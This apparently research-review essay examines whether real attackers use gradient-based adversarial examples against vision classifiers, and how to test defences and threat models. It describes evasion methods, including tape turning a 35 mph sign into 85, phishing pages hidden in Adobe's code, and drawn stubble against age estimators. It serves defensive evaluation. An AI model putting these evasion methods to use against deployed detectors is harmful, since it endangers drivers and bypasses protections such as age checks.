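*Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024) reuses the 100 pages and concludes that real attackers are turning to adversarial techniques. This seems to contradict the earlier paper, but the disagreement is mostly about what counts as adversarial. The later paper includes pages that attackers built using their knowledge of phishing, and acknowledges that these may differ from the attacks studied in computer vision.

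Apruzzese and colleagues concede on one of their slides that they can't prove the claim in their title, *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*: "We cannot prove it (yet)".

### Skilled attackers without gradients

Another of their three case studies was a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past detectors. Entrants received ten pages and had to rewrite each page's code, without changing how the page looked, so that seven increasingly difficult models rated it harmless. Four of the nine entrants succeeded with every page on every model, according to the organiser's account, CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2021 Anti-phishing Evasion Track* (2021).

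Neither the winners, from the security company Kaspersky, nor Ryan Reeves, who came third, used gradients. The Kaspersky team turned each page into a block of encoded text and mixed it with Bible verses, which made the characters look more like ordinary writing. Reeves went through a list of popular websites until he found one that all seven models accepted, Adobe's homepage, and hid the phishing pages inside its code.

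The contest is weaker evidence than it looks, because its rules discouraged algorithmic attacks. Ties went to whoever had sent the fewest queries, and when the Kaspersky team started, the leader already had a perfect score with 343 queries. The team therefore ruled out standard attack methods, which would have needed too many queries. The fourth-place entrant also got a perfect score, but used 9,982 queries.

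The winners knew web code very well. The equivalent attacker against a camera would be a make-up artist or a sign painter rather than a teenager with a pencil. Much of the debate about threat models leaves out this kind of attacker.

Research papers rarely measure attackers' labour. Of the 88 papers on attacks and defences that Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed, three gave a cost in dollars, which covered only expenses, and none measured human effort. The team's poster quotes a practitioner who argues that the expensive part of cybercrime is building a tool that produces varied attacks without leaving an obvious mark on them, rather than the optimisation.

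Attacking a real system takes even more work. Facebook's spam detector, the third case study, has four layers, and the first ones block attacks that depend on sending many queries. Deep learning is most useful in the last layer, which few events reach. The system combines results from several layers and responds after a delay, so an attacker may not learn what stopped them.

### What outsiders can reach

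An attacker's methods depend on what he can access. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 271 people who worked with AI in industry in 2023. Only 4.1% reported that outsiders could reach both the model and its inputs, as a white-box attack requires, while 34.6% reported that outsiders could reach the inputs, whether or not they could reach the model. Almost half (48.1%) said that outsiders couldn't query the model at all.

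The survey also covered how many queries an outsider could send. The last column of the table shows how many queries the black-box attacks in an earlier review needed.

| Queries allowed | Share of practitioners | Black-box attack papers needing this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
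| Unlimited | 15.6% | – |
| No answer | 19.1% | – |

Companies seldom set query limits near the number that most of the attacks in the review needed. An attacker who needs 500 queries can usually send either far too few or as many as he likes.

These percentages describe AI in general. Only 9.2% of the participants' companies were carmakers or their suppliers, and just over half of the participants reported data with between 10 and 1,000 values per input, far fewer than a camera image has. A camera on a street takes input from anybody who walks past, whatever the company's access rules, but the passer-by seldom sees the result. The closest match in the survey is the 7.4% of practitioners who let outsiders submit inputs but showed them no outputs. An expert who can't see the outputs needs a transfer attack, which is developed on a substitute model. He may have a good substitute, since 48.1%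 of the practitioners said they adapt models made by somebody else, and some of those models are public.

### What the incident records contain

The incident databases have grown a great deal since 2022. The updated version of *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2024) compares nine of them as of July 2026. The largest, run by the OECD, had more than 16,600 entries, and the AI Incident Database had more than 1,500. Both draw on press coverage and mix attacks with accidents and ethical complaints.

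Two of the nine collections are large and cover only security. Huntr had more than 2,300 entries and the AI Risk Database had more than 2,000. But Huntr is a bug bounty platform, which pays people for reporting flaws, so an entry doesn't necessarily mean that anyone attacked a product. Other collections are much smaller. MITRE had 31 case studies, and Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) assembled 32 security incidents in *When Your AI Becomes a Target*. They found that many of these incidents came from neglect of ordinary good practice in security and privacy.

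Raff and colleagues examined eight attacks that others had described as real-world cases, most of them from MITRE's list. Academics had carried out several as experiments, and security researchers had reported others to the companies affected. One was plainly a crime, in which fraudsters in China stole photographs, used deepfakes to make the faces respond like live ones, and got past a tax office's face recognition. They then obtained $77 million through false invoices. With that much money at stake, they could have hired an expert to compute an adversarial pattern, but they only needed to impersonate people.

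Raff and colleagues left out cases in which people used no algorithm. Their list therefore shows how rarely they could find a malicious expert, but not how common untrained attackers are.

Crude physical attacks are easier to find. In 2023, activists in San Francisco stopped driverless taxis by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. Drivers hide number plates from cameras with tape, dirt or tinted covers, and vandals damage road signs. These people need no knowledge of machine learning, but they may not cause classification errors, since the taxis, for example, may have recognised the cones correctly.

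Neither the 2022 search nor the list by Raff and colleagues turned up a criminal who had put a gradient-computed pattern in front of a camera. In May 2026, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, a paper on detecting network intrusions, still stated that there was no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to avoid detection. It cites Apruzzese and colleagues for this and doesn't add a new search.

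### Attacks missing from the record

A company can't report an attack that it hasn't noticed. Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, interviewed 28 organisations and found that most lacked the tools to detect attacks on their models. In 2026, Bieringer and colleagues wrote that it was still unknown how a company with limited resources should monitor its systems to catch the most attacks. In the 2023 survey, practitioners rated how likely they were to notice an attack on a scale from 1 to 100. Their answers averaged 50 and varied widely, and Grosse and colleagues judged that they contained too little information to analyse.

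This gap probably affects expert attacks more than vandalism. Anyone can see a cone on a bonnet, but designers of computed stickers often make them look like graffiti or wear. If such a sticker made a car display the wrong speed limit for a few seconds, the driver would probably blame the car. Most of the databases depend on the news, which creates some bias in the other direction because a computed attack makes a better story than a muddy number plate.

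Many of the attacks that people notice probably go unreported. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) studied 264 companies that sell AI products and found that 36% had no channel for outsiders to report security flaws, and only 18% mentioned AI risks in their policies. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) contrasts AI with aviation, which has an established practice of reporting incidents. People who benefit from an attack, such as a child who gets past an age check, have even less reason to report it.

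The third explanation for the missing experts is that few targets are worth their time. Raff and colleagues expect determined attackers to target mainly governments, banks and companies whose models are built into other firms' products. Hospitals also have valuable systems, but criminals find it easier to encrypt a hospital's files and demand a ransom. This explanation is a judgement about incentives, and there is little survey evidence for it. In *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) questioned 139 practitioners and found no characteristic of an organisation that predicted its exposure to attacks.

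Experts may be missing from the records because the rewards are low, in which case they could start attacking soon after camera systems guard something more valuable. They may also be attacking already without being noticed, in which case their absence from the records is no evidence about the risk today. We can't tell from the records which explanation is right, so the lack of known cases is better evidence about which attacks companies usually notice than about which attacks are possible.

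### From four stickers to a strip of tape

An expert may have to succeed only once before anyone can use the attack. The security firm McAfee gave a good example in 2020, after 18 months of research on a Mobileye driver-assistance camera.

The researchers began in a laboratory, with their own sign classifier and a webcam. The classifier still read signs correctly when they were partly covered or had stickers in random places, so the researchers had to design the colour, size and position of each sticker to fool it. When they put four such stickers on a 35 mph sign and showed it to two Teslas from 2016, the cars almost immediately read it as 85.

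The team then removed stickers to find out when the attack would fail, and found that it needed only one strip of black electrical tape, about two inches long, that extended the middle bar of the 3. On a car with an early version of Tesla's cruise control, the misreading made the car accelerate on its own after the driver double-tapped a lever. The researchers braked well before the car reached 85.

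The attack didn't fool a 2020 vehicle with Mobileye's newest camera, although McAfee's test was brief. CBS News' *Tesla tricked into speeding by researchers using electrical tape* adds that Tesla had stopped using Mobileye's cameras in 2016. Claims Journal's *Electrical Tape on Sign Tricked a Tesla Into Speeding in a Test* (2020) quotes Mobileye's response that self-driving cars would also use crowd-sourced maps and other data. McAfee itself called the work "highly academic at this time".

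People can cite this case as evidence for either skilled or unskilled attackers. The researchers began with designed stickers, which took expertise, and then simplified them to tape. A bored teenager might also think of making a 3 look like an 8, but the experiment can't show how many would, because the researchers arrived at the tape through their work on stickers. It is also debatable how much of the error was specific to the machine, since a driver at a distance might read the altered digit as an 8 too. However, McAfee reports that many people who saw the sign didn't realise anybody had changed it.

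Once the attack was in the news, people could copy it with a roll of tape and a sentence of instructions. A computed pattern is nearly as easy to copy if somebody posts the file or sells the print, and some clothing designers already sell patterns meant to confuse cameras. A buyer doesn't need the skill to compute the pattern, but he probably doesn't know which model a camera runs or whether the pattern was ever tested on it. The patches that Bagley and colleagues computed mostly failed on real people who moved and turned, so a shirt with a similar print may well fail too.

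Raff and colleagues point out that retraining a model, for instance every three months, can also shorten the useful life of a shared attack. But a company has to get the new model into its products, and McAfee expected the vulnerable cameras to stay on the road for quite some time.

### What a crowd can find

A crowd can also discover a trick without any expert, because each try adds to the chance that one succeeds, as when a child repeats an age check. Suppose one try in 1,000 succeeds and the tries are independent. The chance of at least one success in 3,000 tries is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%. If an evaluator has 20 volunteers try once each, that chance is only about 2%, so the test could easily miss a weakness that the public finds in a week.

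The expected number of successes is only three, but sharing can make that number much larger. If one of the three people posts a trick that works half the time and 3,000 others copy it, about 1,500 of them succeed.

The 95% depends heavily on the tries being independent, and people tend to have the same ideas. If the 3,000 tries amount to only 100 different ideas, and repeating an idea always gives the same result, the chance of a success falls to about 10%. It also falls if the product may have no weakness that an untrained person can exploit. Suppose there is an even chance of that, and otherwise one try in 500 succeeds. The average is still one in 1,000, but the chance that at least one of 3,000 tries succeeds is just under 50%.

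The person who succeeds must also notice and tell somebody. If only one success in ten leads to a post, the chance that 3,000 independent tries produce a public trick is about 26%. An age check shows its result at once, and children pass their tricks on. A pedestrian who holds up an odd picture as a car drives past usually can't tell whether the car misread it, which makes learning much slower. A lucky success also may not repeat. If a model's answer changes whenever the light does, it will produce many one-off successes that nobody can copy.

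### Whether AI agents replace the expert

By late 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Adapting published attack code to a public sign detector is plausibly such a task, so someone with no training could have an agent compute an adversarial sticker using gradients. Both sides of the debate tend to overlook untrained attackers who use gradients.

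In research from 2025, generative models already did some of the attacker's work, such as writing the phrases for CHAI's signs and drawing the false road signs for DiffSign. But DiffSign almost always failed in digital tests without its gradient step, so a person or an agent still had to run the optimisation.

An agent helps less with the physical work. The attacker still has to print the sticker, mount it on the sign and test whether it fools the car. Recomputed stickers mostly failed on the four production cars tested in 2025, although the researchers already had the expertise that an agent would supply. An agent might design a better attack, or suggest trying a strip of tape before computing a sticker, but it can't easily replace practice drives past the sign. Testing is a much smaller obstacle when people can do it at home, as with an age check on a phone.

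A direct test of whether AI agents can substitute for expertise would recruit people with no machine-learning background and randomly assign them to two groups. One group could use only a search engine, and the other could also use an AI agent. A few experts would attempt the same task for comparison. Everyone would get a week, a small budget for materials and a commercial sign reader on a test bench. The testers should record success, hours and spending, and retest each successful object on a second day. If the agent group did nearly as well as the experts, evaluators could no longer treat expertise as a barrier for that kind of system. The test should include the agents' safeguards, but one model's refusal doesn't prevent an attack if another model will help.

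### Records that would settle the question

Bieringer and colleagues propose a standard form for reporting AI security incidents, which ETSI, a European standards body, has taken as the basis for a standard. The form includes the attacker's intent and resources, which parts of the system the attacker could access, and which defences were in place. These are most of the facts missing from the argument about gradients. However, the form doesn't yet cover systems with several models or components, so it can't properly describe most self-driving cars.

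A useful record of a physical attack would also include the object, or at least the camera's images of it, and the software version. Investigators could then test the object on public models alongside a random pattern of the same size and colours. A computed pattern should often fool the model used to compute it far more reliably than the random one does. Failing to find such a model wouldn't rule out a computed pattern, because the attacker may have used a private substitute model. When the police or a company catch somebody, they can ask whether the idea was the person's own or came from a friend, a website or a chatbot.

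Companies should audit a random sample of all the inputs the system accepted, not just those that are difficult for their models. People should check the sample and trace the successful attacks to their source. If 3,000 randomly chosen successful attacks included no computed pattern, and the investigators could reliably recognise one, they could conclude with 95% confidence that computed patterns make up less than about 0.1% of successful attacks. The audit should also count failed attempts. Without that count, nobody can tell whether untrained people cause most of the known incidents because their methods work or because so many of these people try.

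## Whether protection against one attacker protects against another

A company often can't tell whether experts or untrained people will attack its cameras, so it wants a defence that stops both. Sometimes a test against one attacker necessarily covers another. But a test against small computed changes doesn't necessarily cover everyday ones like tape or make-up, or vice versa, and experiments on whether protection carries over between them have had mixed results.

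### When one test covers two attackers

Let S_A be the set of changes that attacker A can make, and S_B the set that attacker B can make. If every change in S_A is also in S_B, a system that withstands B withstands A. In symbols:

if S_A ⊆ S_B, then R_B ≤ R_A,

where R_A is the share of pictures that the model classifies correctly whatever change A chooses, and R_B is the same for B.

For protection against one attacker to cover another, both must want the same result and start from the same pictures. Extra knowledge can't make an attacker weaker, because the attacker can ignore it. But an expert who can only send altered image files to a server may know far more than a passer-by and still be unable to put tape on a sign, which the passer-by can do.

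Gilmer and colleagues use the term "hardness inversion" for a result in which a defence appears to do better against a strictly stronger attacker. For example, a model might score higher against an attacker who accepts any error than against one who needs a specific error. Every success for the second attacker is also a success for the first, so the test must have missed some attacks that work, often because the search for them got stuck.

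Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, give a clear example of a search getting stuck. Their attacker could rotate a picture by up to 30 degrees and shift it by about 10% of its size in each direction. They searched for damaging combinations in three ways, using a classifier that got 92.6% of unaltered pictures right on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs:

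- A gradient search with 200 steps left the accuracy at 62.7%.
- Picking the worst of ten random combinations reduced it to 20.1%.
- Trying all 775 combinations on a grid reduced it to 2.8%.

The classifier's error rises and falls many times as the picture turns, so a gradient search tends to stop at a nearby peak. An attacker with gradients could also have tried ten random rotations, so the 62.7% reflects the search method more than the classifier.

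The same check works for physical tests. Suppose an expert may put any black and white marks on a sign and fools the classifier in 10% of trials, while a volunteer with black tape fools it in 30%. Unless the difference is due to chance, the expert searched poorly, because the rules also allowed the volunteer's tape marks. If the rules had limited the expert to tiny changes in brightness, the expert could have searched well and still fooled the classifier less often than the volunteer.

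### Why drawn stubble lies outside the budget

Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025) write in their survey *Beyond Vulnerabilities* that most attack scenarios keep changes within a small range ε so that people won't see them. Everyday changes are usually much larger.

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. If an attacker changes every value by 8/255, the Euclidean size of the change (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) is

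(8/255) × √150,528 ≈ 12.

If a child's drawn stubble darkens a tenth of the values by 100/255, its size is

(100/255) × √15,053 ≈ 48.

The stubble is four times as large by this measure. It also changes individual values by 100, far above the usual limit of 8. Even with a Euclidean budget of 12, marks this dark could cover only 0.64% of the picture, roughly a square of 18 by 18 pixels.

A model could therefore withstand every change within the budget and still fail against an eyebrow pencil. Widening the budget to include the stubble doesn't solve the problem. If every value may move by half the brightness range, an attacker can turn any picture into the same uniform grey, and no classifier can do better than guessing. A study of stickers and spectacle frames found that training breaks down well before that point.

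### Rotated pictures

Engstrom and colleagues also tested whether adversarial training on small computed changes helps against rotations and shifts. The table shows accuracy on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10. "Worst case" means the most damaging combination on the grid.

| Training | Digits, unaltered | Digits, worst case | CIFAR-10, unaltered | CIFAR-10, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.3% | 26.0% | 92.6% | 2.8% |
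| Small computed changes | 98.7% | 1.2% | 80.2% | 6.0% |
| Random rotations and shifts | 99.5% | 95.8% | 90.0% | 58.9% |
| Worst of ten random rotations and shifts | 99.5% | 97.3% | 91.3% | 69.2% |

When an attacker could try hundreds of combinations of rotation and shift, training against small changes greatly reduced accuracy on digits. On CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy against this attacker by three points but lowered ordinary accuracy by twelve. The training made little difference against a single random rotation and shift, lowering accuracy from 94.2% to 88.0% on digits and from 60.9% to 58.3% on CIFAR-10.

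Training on the same kind of change the attacker uses worked much better, sometimes with little loss of accuracy. On ImageNet, the worst-of-ten method raised worst-case accuracy from 31.4% to 52.8% with no loss on unaltered pictures, although it made training about six times slower. Training on random rotations alone raised worst-case accuracy by less than two points and lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures by ten.

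### Stickers and spectacle frames

Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019) ran the most direct test for physical attacks in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*. They trained models against small changes and then attacked them with the computed spectacle frames and stop-sign stickers from earlier studies. They added the frames and stickers to image files, which is easier for an attacker than using printed objects.

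The face recogniser had to tell ten people apart. The most robust version, trained with a budget of 8/255, got fewer than 40% of faces right against strong attacks that used the frames, which covered 6.5% of the picture. Its accuracy on bare faces fell by about 20 points, to below 70%. On 40 stop signs, the best version got fewer than 50% right against strong attacks.

Larger perturbation budgets didn't help. Ordinary adversarial training of the face recogniser made no progress at 16/255, and the sign classifiers trained at 32/255 misclassified more than 90% of unaltered signs.

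Wu and colleagues considered two explanations for why models trained on small changes were less able to resist frames and stickers. Either small changes are too hard to learn to resist, or they are the wrong changes to train on. The models resisted small changes much better than frames and stickers, which supports the second explanation.

They then trained models against a rectangle that the attacker could place anywhere and fill with almost any pattern. These models were highly robust to the frames and stickers, although neither had appeared in training. By the nesting argument, a model that withstands every rectangle also withstands a strip of tape that fits inside one, because the tape is one of the patterns the attacker could have chosen. But training only approximates the worst rectangle, and stubble along a whole jaw may not fit inside a small rectangle.

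### Attacks that the training did not include

In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained 48 models against eight attacks and tested how well protection against one attack carried over to others. Their score for each attack compares a model's accuracy with the best accuracy among models trained on that attack, and 100 means the two are equal. The last column below averages the scores for six attacks that the models hadn't trained on, including computed fog, computed snow and warping.

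| Budget in training (brightness levels) | Ordinary accuracy | Score against small changes | Average score against six other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Some protection carries over, since the average rises from 14.0 to 42.3. Beyond a budget of 8, however, more training against small changes weakens the model against everything else. A tester who looked only at the third column would prefer the model trained at 16, even though it does worse than the model trained at 8 on both other measures.

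Training with a Euclidean budget did better, with an average of 50.7 and an ordinary accuracy of 76.8%, possibly because this budget lets the attacker concentrate a large change in a few places, as a sticker does. The budget was still only about 9.4 on the scale used for the stubble above. Training against both kinds of small change at once doubled the computation and raised the average only to 50.9.

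Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues rebuilt the benchmark in a later version of the paper, also released as *Evaluating Robustness to Unforeseen Adversarial Attacks* (2023). It reports plain accuracy averaged over eight attacks, including snow, pixelation and a wood-grain pattern. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 network with ordinary training scored 1.6%. Training against small changes raised this to 10.0% but lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 76.1% to 54.5%. When the changes were limited by Euclidean distance instead, the network scored 13.9% on the attacks and 56.1% on unaltered images.

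With the Euclidean budget, the model loses 20 percentage points of accuracy on ordinary pictures and gains 12.3 on attacked ones. If all errors do equal harm, this budget is worth using only when more than 20 / (20 + 12.3), or about 62%, of all pictures are attacked.

DINOv2 had the best score, 27.7%, and an ordinary accuracy of 86.1%. It is a large model trained on a huge collection of pictures, with no adversarial training. In a smaller test on CIFAR-10, mixing extra patterns into the pictures during adversarial training raised the score from 37.3% to 45.1% and ordinary accuracy from 89.3% to 91.4%. Improving resistance to unfamiliar attacks therefore doesn't always reduce ordinary accuracy.

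Neither benchmark tests attacks by untrained people, because even the snow comes from an optimiser that uses the model's gradients. Kaufmann and colleagues found that unoptimised versions of their attacks lowered accuracy only moderately. Models that handled those versions well also tended to do well on an older test of ordinary image damage, such as blur and noise. The optimised versions behaved more like the small computed changes. An expert and an untrained person can therefore pose different problems even when they use the same kind of change, because only the expert searches for the worst version.

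### Familiar objects in strange positions

Anyone can turn an object over, and that can be enough to make a classifier mislabel it. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) placed 3D models of 30 vehicles and street objects in random positions, and a widely used classifier correctly labelled a median of 3.09% of the views. Some positions were very far from the camera, so the result overstates how often a self-driving car would make such mistakes, but the classifier also failed on many views that people could recognise.

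They then retrained AlexNet, an older network, on the misclassified views. Its error rate on new views of the 30 objects fell from 99.7% to 6.7%. On seven objects left out of the training, but from categories the network had trained on, it fell only from 99.8% to 89.2%. Retraining that protects against an attack using one school bus can therefore fail against the same attack using another. The age classifiers retrained on drawn stubble may have a similar weakness.

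Newer models are better at recognising objects in unusual poses, but the improvement is uneven. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, 2024) reports that Gemini 1.5 was highly robust to such poses, while GPT-4, Claude 3.5 and several specialised vision models were not. Those models are now several generations old, so the result mainly shows that the weakness isn't inevitable.

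### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent work confirms that protection carries over well between attacks with the same kind of budget. *Robustness Tokens* (2025) trained a few extra inputs for DINOv2 against one gradient attack and tested them on others. The largest model's accuracy under attack rose from 1.8% to 60.1%. However, the researchers appear to have computed the test attacks on the original model, so an attacker who also knew the extra inputs might do better.

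Protection carries over less reliably when the type of attack changes. *Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation* (2025) found that the adversarial training methods it compared worked only against the attacks used in training. Methods that clean an image before classifying it worked better against new attacks. But a cleaning method trained on one dataset did much worse on another, both with and without an attack.

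In *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Encoders for Universal Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025), a detector trained on one simple gradient attack identified other gradient attacks with an average accuracy of 99.8%. The detector's F1 score, which balances missed attacks against false alarms, was 84% on an attack the paper describes as physical. Training on a different gradient attack raised that score to 98%.

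Defences for general-purpose models are specialised in the same way. *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that different ways of hardening CLIP produce models that do well on some tests and poorly on others, and that letting two such models learn from each other gives better results than either model alone. Disabling CLIP's text-reading heads is an even more specialised defence, and there is no reason to expect it to stop an attack that uses a strip of tape.

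Adversarial training may be starting to reduce ordinary accuracy less than it used to. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) applied it during a CLIP-type model's initial training on web pictures, rather than afterwards, and reports better robustness with little or no loss of ordinary accuracy. That would remove one of the main objections to training against experts, but it wouldn't show that the model resists make-up.

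A defence can also help other attackers. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) found that attacks built on adversarially trained models transfer better to other models than attacks built on ordinary ones. A company that publishes a hardened model may therefore help experts attack other people's models.

### Second sensors and human reviewers

Some protections work without predicting what the attacker will do to the picture. Suppose a phone unlocks only if both its camera and a depth sensor accept the face. An attacker has to deceive both, so adding the depth sensor can't make unlocking easier for anyone, whether they use gradients or a photograph. But it does make it easier to lock the owner out, because disrupting either the camera or the depth sensor is enough.

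If a car brakes when either of two sensors reports an obstacle, hiding an obstacle becomes harder but faking one becomes easier. Remembering road signs has the same effect, because a sign detected at one moment still counts later. A designer has to decide whether it is worse to miss something real or to react to something fake before choosing the rule.

If a camera misses 30% of attacks, a second sensor misses 10%, and their errors are independent, both will miss only 3%. An attacker can break that independence by choosing an object that fools both. Gilmer and colleagues note that attackers had already fooled a phone that used both depth and ordinary images of the face. A second sensor also helps only if it measures something that the attack changes. A depth sensor can detect a flat photograph, but stubble drawn on a real child leaves the shape of the face almost unchanged.

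Human reviewers would catch many crude disguises, such as a beard on a 12-year-old, but they need time. Ollikka found that people recognised objects in unusual positions better than most models, but did only about as well as deep networks when they saw the pictures briefly. Even then, people made different mistakes from the networks, so a hurried reviewer may still catch some of a model's errors.

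Reviewing every check is rarely practical. Spending ten seconds on each of the 69 million age checks that British services completed in the second half of 2025 would have taken about 190,000 hours. A service could review only faces estimated to be close to the age limit, but it would then miss a child whose false beard adds 20 years to the estimate.

Wu and colleagues point out that detecting an attack does not determine how the system should respond. An age check can require an identity document, but a car at speed must still either brake or keep going, and a false alarm on a motorway can itself be dangerous.

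### An experiment with both attackers

None of these studies tested the same model against both an expert who adapts to it and untrained people with real materials. To find out whether one form of training can protect against both, researchers could train three versions of a sign reader or age estimator on the same pictures. One would get ordinary training, one would train on small computed changes, and one on a mixture of small changes, computed rectangles and everyday marks.

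To test whether protection carries over, experts with full access to the models would design new attacks after training had finished, and volunteers would use kinds of tape, pens or make-up that the training hadn't included. Both groups would work on signs or faces that weren't in the training data, and a real camera would take the pictures. The experts should also try the volunteers' best ideas. Otherwise the test could produce a hardness inversion, in which the models appear more robust to the stronger attacker than to the weaker one.

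The mixture would protect that system against both attackers if, compared with ordinary training, it at least halved both groups' success rates and lowered ordinary accuracy by no more than about one percentage point. If volunteers succeed 20% of the time against the ordinary model, an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 10% would require about 200 separate attempts on each model, at the usual 5% significance level.

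A failure would be harder to interpret, because another mixture might work. The researchers could test this by varying the proportions of computed and everyday changes in the training. If increasing one always weakened protection against the other, even in larger models, that would be good evidence of a real trade-off. If protection against volunteers disappeared whenever they switched materials, the model would have learned to resist only particular marks, and the company would need to keep collecting new ones.

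## How to choose and test a threat model for a safety evaluation

Protection against one attacker often doesn't carry over to another, so an evaluator has to decide which attackers matter before testing anything. For a camera, choosing and testing a threat model takes seven steps:

1. Name the harm.
2. List who would gain from causing it.
3. List their cheapest routes, including those that bypass the classifier.
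4. Set the action space.
5. Choose the levels of effort to test.
6. Test the whole system.
7. State the claim that the results permit.

Suppose a company keeps laptops and client files in a building with a side entrance that nobody watches. A camera compares each visitor's face with photographs of 200 employees. The door opens if a photograph matches and a liveness check detects a real person. After five failed attempts in a row, the camera shuts off for an hour.

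### The harm and who gains from it

The company should write down the harm as a stranger inside the building. Writing "the face recogniser makes a mistake" would leave out a stranger who walks in behind an employee and would count a harmless mix-up between two employees. The company should also write down the opposite harm, an employee locked out at night, because a stricter camera makes lockouts more common.

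| | Untrained visitor | Prepared fraudster | Expert with a substitute model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants | Shelter, or anything easy to carry | Laptops worth £5,000 | Files that a competitor would buy for £50,000 |
| Spends | Ten minutes | Two weeks and £300 | Three months, worth £15,000 |
| Brings | A phone, a printed photograph, clothes from home | Good pictures of one employee, a made-to-order mask | Patterns computed on a public face recogniser, a camera of the same model to practise on |

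The list of attackers should include more than the obvious ones. In *X-rated Compliance Theater*, Lavermicocca, Carminati and Longari (2026) tested age checks on European pornography sites. Their threat model includes minors, adults who may lawfully enter but don't want to show their face or a document, and sellers who find a way past the check and offer it to customers. Similarly, an employee whom the entrance camera keeps rejecting may prop the door open.

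Grosse and colleagues assume that people attack only if the benefit exceeds the cost. If an attack costs C, succeeds with probability p and brings in V, it pays when

p × V > C.

To profit, the fraudster needs a success rate above 6% (300 / 5,000), and the expert needs one above 30% (15,000 / 50,000). If the building held only laptops, the expert would lose money even if the attack always worked, unless the same pattern also opened other companies' doors. The visitor spends almost nothing, so any chance of success is enough.

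An evaluator should nearly always include the untrained visitor, and should add the expert when an attacker stands to gain a lot or when one attack works in many places. This rule is usable, although it leaves out the risk of arrest and people who attack for fun.

### Routes that avoid the classifier

The visitor's easiest route is probably to follow an employee through the door. The fraudster might pose as a courier, and the expert might find it cheaper to pay an employee. In each case the camera either recognises an employee correctly or never sees the intruder.

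People look for an easy method first. The Australian teenagers interviewed by Nansen and colleagues knew they could hide their location with a VPN, but didn't use one because simpler tricks worked, such as opening a new account with a false age.

Suppose following an employee works half the time and a photograph works 2% of the time. Halving the camera's error rate would barely reduce the number of strangers in the building, so the company should spend its money on a turnstile. It should still test the camera, because fooling it may be the easiest way in once the turnstile is in place.

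### What the attackers may show the camera

Nobody watches the entrance, so the action space is anything a person can carry to the door and hold up or wear. Gilmer and colleagues would call this unconstrained input, apart from physical limits. A perturbation budget does not apply. If a remote guard checked every picture before the door opened, attackers would have to look like ordinary people with uncovered faces, and the evaluator could drop the phone and the paper mask from the test.

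The rules should also specify how many tries the fraudster gets. Five per visit matches the lockout, but the fraudster can come back the next night. Breaking the lock is outside this action space, and a locksmith can test how well the lock resists it.

The three columns of the table above serve as the levels of effort, and an evaluator could score them for attack potential. A fourth level, which is easy to forget, is an untrained visitor who wears a copy of the expert's pattern. If the expert succeeds, volunteers should try the same object without the expert's help.

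The test should begin by measuring how often the recogniser admits strangers who are not attempting an attack. If it wrongly matches one pair of faces in 100,000, a stranger compared with 200 employees has about a 0.2% chance of getting in with a bare face. A trial that sent 150 strangers to the door would have only about a one in four chance of seeing any of them admitted. Running many thousands of photographs through the software would measure the rate better.

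### Panels of untrained people

The evaluator must still choose which of the allowed objects to try. The simplest way to find out what untrained people would do is to ask some. Nansen and colleagues held discussions in groups of two to four, where one child's story prompted another's. An evaluator could use the same format, explain the entrance in two sentences and let each group try its ideas on a spare camera. Rewarding success would help. So would recruiting from several towns or age groups, because friends tend to know the same tricks.

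A standard formula, the Good–Turing estimate, helps to decide when to stop collecting suggestions. The chance that the next suggestion is new is roughly the number of suggestions that only one person has made, divided by the total number of suggestions. If 30 volunteers make 120 suggestions and 18 occur only once, that chance is 18 / 120, or 15%. Another ten volunteers with four suggestions each would probably add a few new ideas.

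A panel of volunteers can't measure how often the public will attack, because volunteers have permission to try and don't have the doubts that deter some people. One 13-year-old girl, for example, told Nansen and colleagues that she hadn't tried to get past an age check because she knew she wouldn't "look the part" and thought the rules were there for a reason.

### Simulated edits and real photographs

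Software can draw a hundred disguises on a thousand faces overnight, as Sarridis and colleagues did on a smaller scale with stubble and lipstick. The results help evaluators choose which physical disguises to make, but can greatly overstate how well those disguises work, as in the face-paint experiment.

An evaluator should therefore build a sample of the simulated disguises, including some that did badly in simulation as well as the best ones, and photograph them with the installed camera. Testing only the best ones can reveal disguises that work less well than the simulation predicted, but it would miss any that did badly in simulation and work well in practice.

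Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021) ran this kind of check on computed patches in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*. They produced 100 patches, printed the ten that did best digitally and photographed each beside nine objects, such as a banana and a backpack. In the photographs, the classifier gave the attackers' chosen category an average confidence of 0.31, more than half the digital figure. The standard deviation was 0.32, so some combinations worked very well and others hardly at all, and an evaluator can't identify the most dangerous patches from the average alone.

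### Everyday objects that mislead a model

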